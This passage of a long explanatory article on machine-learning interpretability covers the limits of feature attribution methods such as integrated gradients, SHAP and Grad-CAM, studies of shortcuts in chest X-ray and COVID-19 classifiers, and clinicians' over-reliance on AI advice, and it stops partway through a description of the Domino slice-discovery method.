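If $\eta H$ is 0.1, ten more training steps reduce the original change to about 35% of its size. The full method applies this calculation to all the weights, accounts for momentum and other features of real training, and adds up the effects of every step in the stage.

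The researchers checked the estimates by retraining models without a given stage. The average correlation between estimated and real effects was 0.95 for handwritten digits. For photographs of faces, it was 0.55 for the first of three stages, 0.70 for the second and 0.84 for the third. The effects of early stages are harder to estimate because errors in the approximation can grow with every later step.

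They also used the method to find where a shortcut came from. A network that learns to recognise blond hair may rely on gender, as in one of Delzer and Bender's datasets. The researchers divided the network's training into ten stages and estimated how much each had contributed to predicting gender. Retraining without the two highest-scoring stages made the network worse at predicting gender, as they had hoped, while leaving out the lowest-scoring stage made it better.

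To do this they had to name gender as the suspected shortcut, so the method can only trace a fault that is already known. It also works best when the fault entered training at a particular time. When they scattered images with a planted trigger throughout training in another experiment, the scores identified the responsible batches less reliably. The mark at the invented hospital would cause the same problem, because marked X-rays of ill patients would appear in nearly every batch.

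## Proofs about what feature attributions cannot reveal

Particular methods failed on particular models in the planted-fault tests, so a better method might still succeed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim, 2022) shows that if the model could be any of a fairly wide range of functions, the scores from a method that satisfies completeness and linearity can be no more useful than guessing for some common questions. This limits how much a large family of methods can improve, including integrated gradients and SHAP, two of the most popular.

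### Completeness and linearity

Feature attributions compare an input $x$ with a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for the absence of information. For images it is often a black picture. A method is complete if the scores $\phi_i$ of all the features add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline. It is linear if the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their separate scores:

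$$\sum_i \phi_i(F) = F(x) - F(x'), \qquad \phi_i(aF + bG) = a\,\phi_i(F) + b\,\phi_i(G)$$

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients and argued for it from properties like these. They had looked for an experimental test of attribution methods, but none they could think of distinguished a bad method from a misbehaving model or from the effects of feeding the model unnatural images. Their method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and adds up the gradient along the way:

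$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Adding up a function's slope along a path gives its total change along that path, so the method is complete. In practice, a program approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), applies the Shapley average to the features of an input. To do this it needs a value for every set $S$ of features. The usual choice is the model's average output when the features in $S$ keep their values and the others take values from randomly chosen data:

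$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[F(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

The scores add up to the output for $x$ minus the average output, which here replaces the single baseline. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They proved that only Shapley values satisfy it together with two other conditions: an absent feature must score zero, and a feature's score must not fall when a change to the model makes the feature contribute more.

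Two attribution methods can disagree even if both are complete and linear. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), where the output is 1. Integrated gradients attributes all of the output to the first number, because it is the smaller one everywhere on the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values split the output equally between the two numbers, because it stays at 0 until both have changed.

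### Two models with the same attribution

Suppose a lender scores applicants by a single number $x$, such as income. The baseline is 0 and one applicant has $x = 2$. One model is $f(x) = x$. Another, $g$, is $3x$ up to $x = 1$ and $4 - x$ after that.

| | $f$ | $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| Output at 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slope from 0 to 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Slope from 1 to 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Output at 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 2 × (½ × 1 + ½ × 1) = 2 | 2 × (½ × 3 − ½ × 1) = 2 |
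| Output at 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.9 |

Both models give income an attribution of 2, but a small rise in income would help the applicant under $f$ and hurt them under $g$. With only one feature, completeness fixes the attribution at $F(2) - F(0)$, so every complete method gives this result. More generally, for any attribution $c$ and any slope $s$ on the stretch from 1 to 2, a function with slope $c - s$ on the stretch from 0 to 1 has attribution $c$.

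The plain gradient at 2 is 1 for $f$ and −1 for $g$, which is what the applicant wants to know. But Sundararajan and colleagues give an example where the gradient looks like the worse method. Their function rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, even though $x$ is the only reason the output isn't 0. Integrated gradients gives 1. The gradient measures the effect of a tiny change from the current input, while integrated gradients accounts for the difference between the current output and the baseline's. Both are correct, but people who see a single score can easily take it as the answer to the other question.

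### Reading an explanation as a hypothesis test

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user of an explanation as somebody carrying out a hypothesis test. The user wants to know whether the model has some property, such as a score that rises with income near this applicant. They see the attribution $\phi$ and conclude "yes" with probability $h(\phi)$. Let $\mathcal{F}_1$ be the possible models that have the property and $\mathcal{F}_0$ the possible models that have the contrary one. The user's true-positive and true-negative rates are

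$$\text{TPR} = \inf_{F \in \mathcal{F}_1} h(\phi(F)), \qquad \text{TNR} = \inf_{F \in \mathcal{F}_0} \bigl[1 - h(\phi(F))\bigr]$$

where "inf" means the lowest value, so these are the rates for the least favourable model of each kind. Somebody who ignores the explanation and says "yes" with probability $p$ has rates of $p$ and $1 - p$, which add up to 1. The theorem says that for a complete and linear method, no way of reading the scores does better:

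$$\text{TPR} + \text{TNR} \le 1$$

The proof makes two main assumptions. First, the question concerns the model's behaviour in a small neighbourhood of the input, while the baseline, or some of the data that SHAP averages over, lies outside that neighbourhood. Second, the class of possible models is rich enough that, for any model, it contains others that behave the same in the neighbourhood but differ enough elsewhere to change the attribution. Piecewise linear functions with enough pieces meet this second condition, and neural networks easily do too.

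Most of the proof follows from the lender's two models. The user sees an attribution of 2 for both and says "yes" with the same probability, $p = h(2)$. The true-positive rate can't be above $p$, because $f$ has the property, and the true-negative rate can't be above $1 - p$, because $g$ lacks it. Linearity helps extend the argument to many features. When a model adds up a separate function of each feature, integrated gradients and SHAP score each feature by the change in its own function, so the same argument works for any feature.

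Changing the baseline shows how the first assumption affects attributions. If the baseline were 1 instead of 0, $f$ would get an attribution of 1 and $g$ would get −1, and both signs would be right. But the lender's customer has no way of knowing that 1 is the better baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of these methods, concludes that all of them rely on such assumptions and recommends that developers report the baseline and similar choices with every heat map.

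### Spurious features

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to recourse, which means telling people how to change their situation to get a better decision, as in the lender's case. They also apply it to finding out whether a model is sensitive to a spurious feature. Two more functions show the difficulty. One rises by 2 between 0 and 1 and is then flat, so at $x = 2$ the feature has an attribution of 2 although small changes to it do nothing. The other rises by 2 and then falls by 2, so at $x = 2$ the attribution is 0 although the output is dropping steeply.

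For shortcuts like a copyright tag or a scanner's mark, however, we usually want to know how the output would change if the mark were removed entirely, and a complete method can answer that exactly. If the baseline is the same image without the mark, and the method treats the mark as one feature, then only that feature differs and its score must equal the change in output. The theorem doesn't apply because the baseline is the case we are asking about. But running the model on both images gives the same number without an attribution method, and somebody has to suspect the mark before choosing that baseline.

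An ordinary baseline differs from the input in many features at once, which makes the scores harder to interpret. The invented wolf classifier gave a score of 0.9 if either of two patches of snow was visible and 0.1 otherwise. If the baseline is an image with every patch hidden, Shapley values give each patch of snow 0.4 and the animal 0. This correctly singles out the snow, but 0.4 is not the effect of removing any single patch, since hiding one patch would change nothing and hiding both patches of snow would lower the score by 0.8.

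SHAP can also miss the feature that settles the output. Take a model with two yes-or-no features, all four combinations equally common:

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 4 |

For the input (1, 1), the first feature guarantees an output of 1 whatever the second one is. The average output is 1.5. It is 1 with the first feature fixed, 0.5 with the second fixed and 1 with both fixed, so

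$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(1 - 1.5) + (1 - 0.5)\bigr] = 0, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(0.5 - 1.5) + (1 - 1)\bigr] = -0.5$$

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) reviews cases like this, where a relevant feature scores zero and irrelevant ones don't, and reports that there are arbitrarily many such models. By definition, the scores divide up the difference between this output and the average output. A developer who read them as a list of what the classifier relied on for this input would wrongly conclude that it used the irrelevant features and ignored the relevant one. This can happen even without a rich class of models.

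### Asking the model directly

Running the model resolves most of these puzzles. Evaluating the lender's models at 2.1 shows which of them rewards a higher income. Bilodeau and colleagues' positive finding is that once the user has a well-defined question about the model's behaviour, evaluating the model repeatedly near the input can answer it, and can do better than many elaborate attribution methods.

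An image has too many pixels for anyone to explore its whole neighbourhood in this way, but narrower questions take much less work to answer. Lapuschkin and colleagues needed only an edited photograph to test whether the horse classifier would still recognise a horse without the copyright tag. A heat map had prompted that test. The theorem concerns what someone can conclude from the scores alone, so it has little bearing on using explanations as a source of suspicions.

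### Do real networks behave like the worst case?

The theorem's rates are for the worst-case model in the class, and training might rarely produce a model like it. Bilodeau and colleagues address this with a proof about the average case, but the result depends on which cases are averaged, so it doesn't give an error rate for trained networks in general. Their experiments are better evidence that the problem occurs in practice. In them, complete and linear methods often did little better than guessing at tasks like those in the theorem. Methods that fail at these tasks can still help with other questions. For example, heat maps have led people to shortcuts that later tests confirmed.

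Some models are safe. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, consider any method that is complete, linear and gives zero to features the model ignores. For a smooth model, they show that its scores equal the gradient multiplied by the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder:

$$\phi(x, F) = \nabla F(x) \odot (x - x') + r, \qquad \lVert r \rVert \le \frac{L_x\, d}{2}\, M$$

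Here $\odot$ multiplies feature by feature, $d$ is the number of features, $M$ is the model's greatest curvature and $L_x$ measures the method's sensitivity to changes in the model. A linear model has no curvature, so the remainder is zero and the sign of each score shows which way the output would move. The guarantee breaks down at 1, where the lender's $g$ turns sharply. The bound also grows with the number of features, so it guarantees very little for an image with 100,000 pixel values unless the network is almost perfectly linear.

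*Sum-of-Parts* (2023), which proposes scoring groups of features instead of single ones, calls the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues unsurprising, because nobody should expect a linear summary to capture a highly non-linear model. This seems too dismissive, since the function $g$ has just two straight pieces and people do read the sign of an attribution as a direction. *Sum-of-Parts* does usefully prove that single-feature scores fail even for very simple functions in which one group of features is correlated. The two patches of snow show why someone would prefer to score a group.

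The theorem doesn't apply to methods that aren't complete, such as the plain gradient and LIME. LIME's weights for the wolf photograph added up to 0.54, but hiding everything lowered the score by 0.8. A later set of proofs shows that falling outside the theorem doesn't make a method reliable.

### When an explanation rules anything out

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines an informative explanation by what it adds to the user's knowledge. Before seeing the explanation, the user knows that the model belongs to a certain class of models and knows its output for one input. The explanation narrows down the possible models. It counts as informative if, on a random sample of other inputs, there is some chance that it rules out a pattern of outputs that was possible before.

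By this standard the gradient is informative for linear models, because the gradient and one output determine the whole function. It can stop being informative if small, rapid oscillations are added. The function $x + 0.001\sin(5000x)$ stays within 0.001 of $x$, but its slope varies between −4 and 6. For the class of all differentiable functions, gradients are completely uninformative, because for any gradient at one point, some function in the class has that gradient and any chosen outputs at the other points of a finite sample. Gradients become informative again when both their size and their rate of change are limited. SHAP is informative for decision trees with a known depth limit and uninformative for trees of unlimited depth.

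Günther and colleagues proved that if one gradient or SHAP explanation is uninformative for a class of functions, any finite number of them is too. The result concerns what a user can rule out with certainty, so a developer who sees the same corner highlighted in 500 images still has good reason to think the corner matters, even if some bizarre function would produce the same maps. The researchers leave arguments from probability to future work, and they say explanations can be a useful heuristic for debugging. Their proofs cover only tabular data.

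The same group proved a guarantee about discarding features that could help someone looking for shortcuts. Scientists often average the size of a feature's SHAP values over a dataset and discard the feature if the average is small. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) constructed a model whose output clearly depends on a feature, even though the feature's SHAP value is zero for every input that can occur in the data. This can happen because SHAP also runs the model on combinations of values that never occur together, and the model's outputs for those combinations can cancel the feature's effect in the SHAP calculation.

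The remedy is to shuffle each column of the data separately before calculating the SHAP values. Shuffling can create impossible patients, such as a two-year-old who is 180 centimetres tall. If a feature's SHAP value is zero throughout this wider range of inputs, the model ignores the feature there, and a small average means that the feature matters little. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved a similar result for KernelSHAP, the usual approximation. A hospital could use this to check that a classifier ignores which scanner a patient went to. A large value would be harder to interpret, since the model might use the scanner only for impossible patients.

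*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, meaning that one nearly duplicates another. A complete ranking puts every pair of features in order. If a scanner's mark and a slight brightening always occur together, one training run may produce a network that relies on the mark, and the next may produce one that relies on the brightening. A faithful ranking would have to change between the two networks, so it would not be stable. Averaging over many retrained networks gives a stable answer, but that answer may not describe the one network a hospital uses.

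Developers can also publish what the explanation leaves out. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, suggest attaching a card that describes where an explanation holds. In their example, a decision tree trained on German credit records rejects a loan applicant, and the explanation is advice to build up savings of 100 Deutschmarks. According to the card, this advice still holds if the applicant saves more, and regardless of their housing, but only if they don't open a checking account. A developer might well want to know why opening an account could lead to a rejection, and the advice alone would have given them no reason to ask.

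## Chest X-ray classifiers: heat maps, hidden shortcuts and doctors' judgement

Real chest X-rays contain marks much like the scanner mark at the invented hospital. Technicians place a small metal token in the corner of the image to show which side of the patient is which, and the tokens differ between hospitals. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, investigated whether networks use differences like this.

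The study used 158,323 X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a group of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia labels were far more common at Mount Sinai (34.2% of images) than at the NIH (1.2%) or in Indiana (1.0%). A network trained on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two places, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

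The 0.931 is suspicious even without the Indiana result, because the same network scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. The pooled figure is higher because it includes comparisons between hospitals, which are easy to get right by guessing that the Mount Sinai patient is the ill one. Suppose a program ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image. If $a$ is the share of pneumonia images that come from Mount Sinai and $b$ is the share of the other images that do, then

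$$\text{AUC} = a(1-b) + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[ab + (1-a)(1-b)\bigr] = \frac{1 + a - b}{2}$$

The square bracket covers pairs from the same hospital, where the program does no better than chance. In the whole collection $a$ is about 0.91 and $b$ about 0.20, so the formula gives 0.86. Zech and colleagues got 0.861 when they tried such a program on their test images.

### Recognising the hospital

A network trained to identify which hospital an X-ray came from was right for more than 99.9% of the images from Mount Sinai and the NIH. Its heat maps highlighted the metal token, but the token wasn't necessary. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

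These maps explain the network that recognised hospitals rather than the one that detected pneumonia, so they show only that a pneumonia classifier could have used the token. Zech and colleagues provided better evidence with an experiment. They drew five samples of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every sample, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, but the share of cases from each hospital varied.

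| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the networks did on new images from the same hospitals, but they did no better on images from Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the images showed pneumonia, but the pattern is hard to explain unless the networks were using the hospital as a shortcut. The experiment doesn't show which visible feature they used to recognise the hospital.

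Training and using a classifier at a single hospital doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. Another network identified whether a portable X-ray at Mount Sinai came from a ward or the emergency department, without error on 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards. The researchers later looked through the images and found that the departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed.

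### COVID-19 detectors

In 2020 many researchers trained COVID-19 detectors on X-rays of infected patients from one source and uninfected patients from another. Any consistent difference between the sources then predicts the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks in the same way to see what the networks learned (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020; journal version 2021). Their first dataset combined 408 images of COVID-19, mostly from scientific publications and websites, with 112,120 older images from the NIH. The positive and negative images in their second dataset all came from the region around Valencia in Spain, but still from separate collections.

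Networks trained on the first dataset did well on held-back images from it but lost half of their predictive performance on the Spanish ones. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did much worse on the other dataset. Simpler models had the same problem, so the networks' complexity did not explain the drop. The drop also persisted when the researchers counted Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease, so infected patients with normal-looking lungs did not fully explain it either.

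This made a shortcut likely but didn't identify it, so DeGrave and colleagues first used heat maps from Expected Gradients, which averages integrated gradients over many baselines, in this case X-rays of uninfected patients. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted side markers, arrows that authors had drawn on published images, the edges of the image and the diaphragm.

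They then trained generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another learns to distinguish them from real ones. One generator turned negative X-rays into positive-looking ones and a second did the reverse, and applying both in turn had to restore the original image. The generators changed the haziness of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but they also added or removed side markers and altered the borders. These images alone show how the two collections differ, but not what the classifiers use. The researchers therefore ran the classifiers on the altered images and found that their outputs reliably switched. This suggests that the alterations included most of what the classifiers relied on, but because a generator changes many things at once, the changes to the lungs could have caused the switch.

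Simple edits to the X-rays settled whether the classifier relied on particular features. When the researchers swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the classifier's odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell to about 1/280 of their previous value for the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's score as much, and only four raised the negative image's score as much. In another image, moving the patient's shoulders to the top corners, where they usually appeared in the positive images, multiplied the odds by about 700.

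As with the horse photographs, the heat maps were useful because they suggested what to edit. The edits show that the classifier responds to markers and shoulders, but not how much each contributed to the drop in performance.

DeGrave and colleagues also warn that testing at an outside hospital can miss a shortcut. Patients' position differed between positive and negative images in both datasets, so a network that relied on position would keep some of its accuracy in Spain. They conclude that genuine signs of disease accounted for only a minority of the networks' performance. This is plausible, but they did not measure how much of the remaining half came from shortcuts that transferred.

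Shortcuts have remained a problem. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) attributes to them much of the shortage of clinically usable COVID-19 models a year into the pandemic, and notes that adding more data doesn't necessarily help. It recommends checking the data before training. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) did this with "detectives", classifiers that can each detect only one property of an image, such as its sharpness. If a detective can separate the positive images from the negative ones, a diagnostic model could use that property as a shortcut. The detectives for sharpness and contrast could both do this in COVIDx, a public dataset that computer scientists had assembled, but neither could in three datasets that medical professionals had curated.

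### Finding the disease and finding the error

Medical papers often say that a heat map "localises" something, which can mean either that it overlaps the diseased part of the body or that it helps people find out where the classifier goes wrong. Authors commonly offer the overlap as evidence that the map helps people find errors. *HybridCATNet* (2026), which presents a pneumonia classifier, compared heat maps with radiologists' annotations on 300 X-rays. The highlighted regions covered more than 70% of the annotated area in 92.7% of the X-rays, and the paper treats this as support for its claim that the system is transparently interpretable. *IHRAS* (2025), which describes a system that writes X-ray reports, says that heat maps let clinicians audit whether the system's decisions are anatomically plausible.

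Such an audit could expose a classifier that relies on a metal token, but it would miss many other errors. If a classifier mistakes harmless scarring for pneumonia, the map may highlight the scar, which is a plausible place for pneumonia. A shortcut can also lie in the same place as the disease. A classifier that relied on image sharpness might well respond most to the lungs, because they contain a lot of fine detail, and its maps would then look reassuring. Finding out which patients a classifier fails on requires counting its errors by patient group.

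### How Grad-CAM works

Both of these systems use Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed for convolutional networks, the usual kind of image network at the time. A late layer of such a network contains many feature maps, each of which records how strongly a learned pattern appears at each position in the image. Grad-CAM gives feature map $A^k$ a weight, which is the average effect of its $Z$ cells on the score $y^c$ for class $c$. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero, an operation called ReLU:

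$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad L^c = \text{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Bigr)$$

Suppose a layer has four cells and two feature maps, one for haze in the lungs and one for a metal token. The token comes from a hospital with few pneumonia patients, so the network has learned to lower the pneumonia score when the token appears. The weights are 1 for haze and −2 for the token.

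| Cell | Haze | Token | Weighted sum | Heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0 | 3 | −6 | 0 |
| Top right | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The heat map shows only the haze, although the token has the largest effect in the image and may cause the network to miss the pneumonia. Selvaraju and colleagues discard negative values because they want to show what supports a class, and in photographs of several objects the negative areas probably belong to other objects. But the discarded values may be the important ones for someone investigating a missed diagnosis.

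Grad-CAM maps are also coarse. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the last convolutional layer had 14 by 14 cells. On an X-ray 2,000 pixels wide, each cell would cover a square about 140 pixels across.

### Heat maps against radiologists' outlines

CheXlocalize is a public collection of chest X-rays on which radiologists have outlined abnormalities. Its developers used outlines like these to test seven attribution methods, including Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and LRP, on ten findings. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines and three others drew a second set, which showed how well radiologists agree.

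The main measure was intersection over union. If $H$ is the highlighted area and $R$ is the area inside the reference outline, it is

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|H \cap R|}{|H \cup R|}$$

A heat map that covers a small tumour completely but is four times as large has an intersection over union (IoU) of only 0.25. The developers therefore also used the hit rate, the share of images where the map's brightest point falls inside the outline. One map of a pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) had an IoU of 0.078 but counted as a hit.

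Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven, but it was worse than the second group of radiologists. On average its IoU was about a quarter lower than theirs and its hit rate 29% lower. The results varied considerably by finding:

- For lung lesions, which are often small, Grad-CAM's IoU was 76% below the radiologists' and its hit rate 66% below.
- For support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, its IoU was only 0.16 and its hit rate about 36%, although the classifier detected them with an AUC of 0.969.
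- For consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) and atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), its IoU was higher than the radiologists'. It didn't have a significantly higher hit rate for any finding.

Grad-CAM did worst on small areas and complicated shapes. The radiologists' best average IoU was only 0.72, for enlarged hearts, so the outlines are an imperfect standard.

The developers scored the methods only on images where the finding was present and there was a highlighted area to compare, because they didn't want to penalise a heat map for the classifier's mistakes. That is a reasonable way to test whether heat maps find disease, but it makes the main scores almost no use for judging whether the maps reveal mistakes.

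### Why poor overlap is ambiguous

When a heat map doesn't highlight the disease, the error could be in the classifier or in the map. For example, a pneumothorax classifier may rely on the collapsed lung or, like the one Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined, partly on the chest drain.

| Classifier relies on | Heat map | Overlap with the collapsed lung |
|---|---|---|
| Lung | Faithful | Good |
| Lung | Unfaithful | Usually poor |
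| Drain | Faithful | Poor |
| Drain | Unfaithful | Poor, or good by accident |

In the third row, the poor overlap correctly warns of a shortcut, which is what heat maps are for. In the second row, the same poor overlap might lead a hospital to reject a sound classifier. CheXlocalize's developers conclude that they can't tell which of these explains their results. In the last row, a map that tends to highlight the lungs whatever the classifier does would make a bad classifier look good.

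When a heat map misses a support device, it is hard to tell whether the map is inaccurate or the classifier relied partly on something else. Grad-CAM's coarse cells can't trace a thin tube, so the map may well be inaccurate. But patients with tubes are often very ill, and the classifier might recognise them partly from other signs, such as how they were positioned for the scan. Erasing the tubes from some images and running the classifier again would help to tell which explanation is right.

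Another approach is to build a classifier whose heat map can't be unfaithful in this way. *MedicalPatchNet* (2026) classifies each patch of an X-ray separately and combines the results, so the patches' own scores form the map. Its AUC on the ten CheXlocalize findings was 0.907, compared with 0.908 for a standard network. If such a map highlights the wrong place, the error is in the classifier. But the map is not a post-hoc explanation, and the method doesn't help a hospital that already has a standard network.

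### Doctors and a deliberately biased model

The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers of medical software to make their models' logic transparent, so that clinicians can review it. This assumes that clinicians will notice when the logic is bad. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this assumption with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states.

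The participants read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. They judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause in each patient. They assessed two patients without a model and then six with a model's predictions. A standard model made the predictions for three of the six, and a deliberately biased model made the rest. The researchers randomly chose half of the participants to see heat maps as well as the predictions.

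One biased model gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, its heat maps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, well away from the lungs. The maps therefore showed the fault about as clearly as a heat map can.

Participants were right 73.0% of the time on their own. The table shows how this changed, in percentage points.

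| | Predictions only | Predictions and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, the heat maps improved accuracy by an estimated 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). A modest benefit is therefore possible, but even a 7.2-point improvement would have left participants less accurate than with no model. People in the dog-breed studies also often failed to reject a faulty model after seeing its explanations, but here the participants were professionals judging images from their own field. They were reading case descriptions, however, and might be more careful with a patient in front of them.

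### Over-reliance

Clinicians may follow bad advice simply because it comes from a computer, a tendency called automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

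| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

An explanation might improve how doctors use a model's advice, by giving them a reason to doubt it, or worsen it, by making the advice more persuasive. Studies that measure only average accuracy can't distinguish the two effects. Suppose a doctor working alone is right about 70% of patients and, when given a model's advice, adopts it without further thought in 20% of cases. Suppose adding a heat map raises that 20% to 40%, only because the advice looks more impressive.

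| Model's advice | Doctor's accuracy without heat map | With heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 76% | 82% |
| Wrong | 56% | 42% |

If 90% of the advice is correct, the doctor's overall accuracy rises from 74% to 78%, even though the heat map contains no information and makes the doctor worse at catching errors. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, accuracy was slightly higher with heat maps for both models, so there is no sign that the maps had this effect.

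This example is relevant to several studies that report a benefit. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) found that explanations improved accuracy, but it included only cases where the advice was correct, so anything that increased agreement with the system would have looked helpful.

*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026) reports that Grad-CAM maps raised radiologists' accuracy from 96.7% to 99.9% on 912 images and cut reading time by about a quarter. Only three radiologists took part, and each saw every scan first without the map and then with it. A second look might have improved accuracy and speed even without the map. The maps matched the tumours well, with an average IoU of 0.72, so some of the benefit may be real. But it would come from showing radiologists where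 to look for a tumour rather than when to distrust the model.

Some direct evidence also suggests that clinicians follow advice too readily when it comes with an explanation. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (2025), ten clinicians predicted whether patients would need to be admitted to hospital. They agreed with the system 86% of the time on average and often went along with it when it was wrong. More experienced clinicians agreed more often, the opposite of what the mammogram study would suggest, but ten people are too few to say much about experience. The cases the system got wrong also seemed to be harder, which gives clinicians more reason to accept help.

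In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Feature attributions often improved clinicians' opinions of a system, but their effect on decisions and automation bias was less clear. In several studies, explanations based on similar examples or named concepts were associated with improvements in both opinions and objective measures. The reviewers call the research methodologically fragile, so these findings justify testing those methods more rigorously but don't establish that they work.

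The most encouraging result comes from one of the 57 studies reviewed in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026). The study deliberately gave clinicians both correct and incorrect recommendations, and scored them on accepting the correct ones and rejecting the incorrect ones. Clinicians did better with explanations than without. Because the score combines the two, some or all of the gain could have come from accepting more of the correct recommendations. The review also lists this study among three that found signs of over-reliance or related biases.

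## Slice discovery: finding groups of inputs on which a classifier fails

A radiologist went through a pneumothorax classifier's mistakes, noticed what they had in common, and discovered that the classifier did badly on patients without chest drains. Slice discovery methods try to automate this. They take a classifier and a set of labelled inputs, and look for groups of inputs that share a property and have an unusually high error rate. This is mainly useful when nobody has recorded the property.

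### How Domino works

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma et al., 2022) introduced a method of the same name that many later researchers have built on or used for comparison. The method embeds the images, groups them and describes each group in words.

Domino embeds each image, or turns it into a list of numbers, using a separate network such as CLIP, which learned from images and their captions to give a picture and a fitting phrase similar lists. For example, a photograph of a dog in snow gets a list similar to the one for the words "dog in the snow". Domino needs only the outputs of the classifier under investigation, not its internal activations.

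Domino then fits a mixture model, which assumes that each image belongs to one of $k$ hidden groups. Each group has its own typical embedding, its own mix of true labels and its own mix of classifier outputs. If image $i$ has embedding $z_i$, true label $y_i$ and output $\hat y_i$, the method chooses groups $S_1, \dots, S_k$ to maximise

$$\sum_i \log \sum_{j=1}^{k} P(S_j)\, P(z_i \mid S_j)\, \bigl[P(y_i \mid S_j)\, P(\hat y_i \mid S_j)\bigr]^{\gamma}$$

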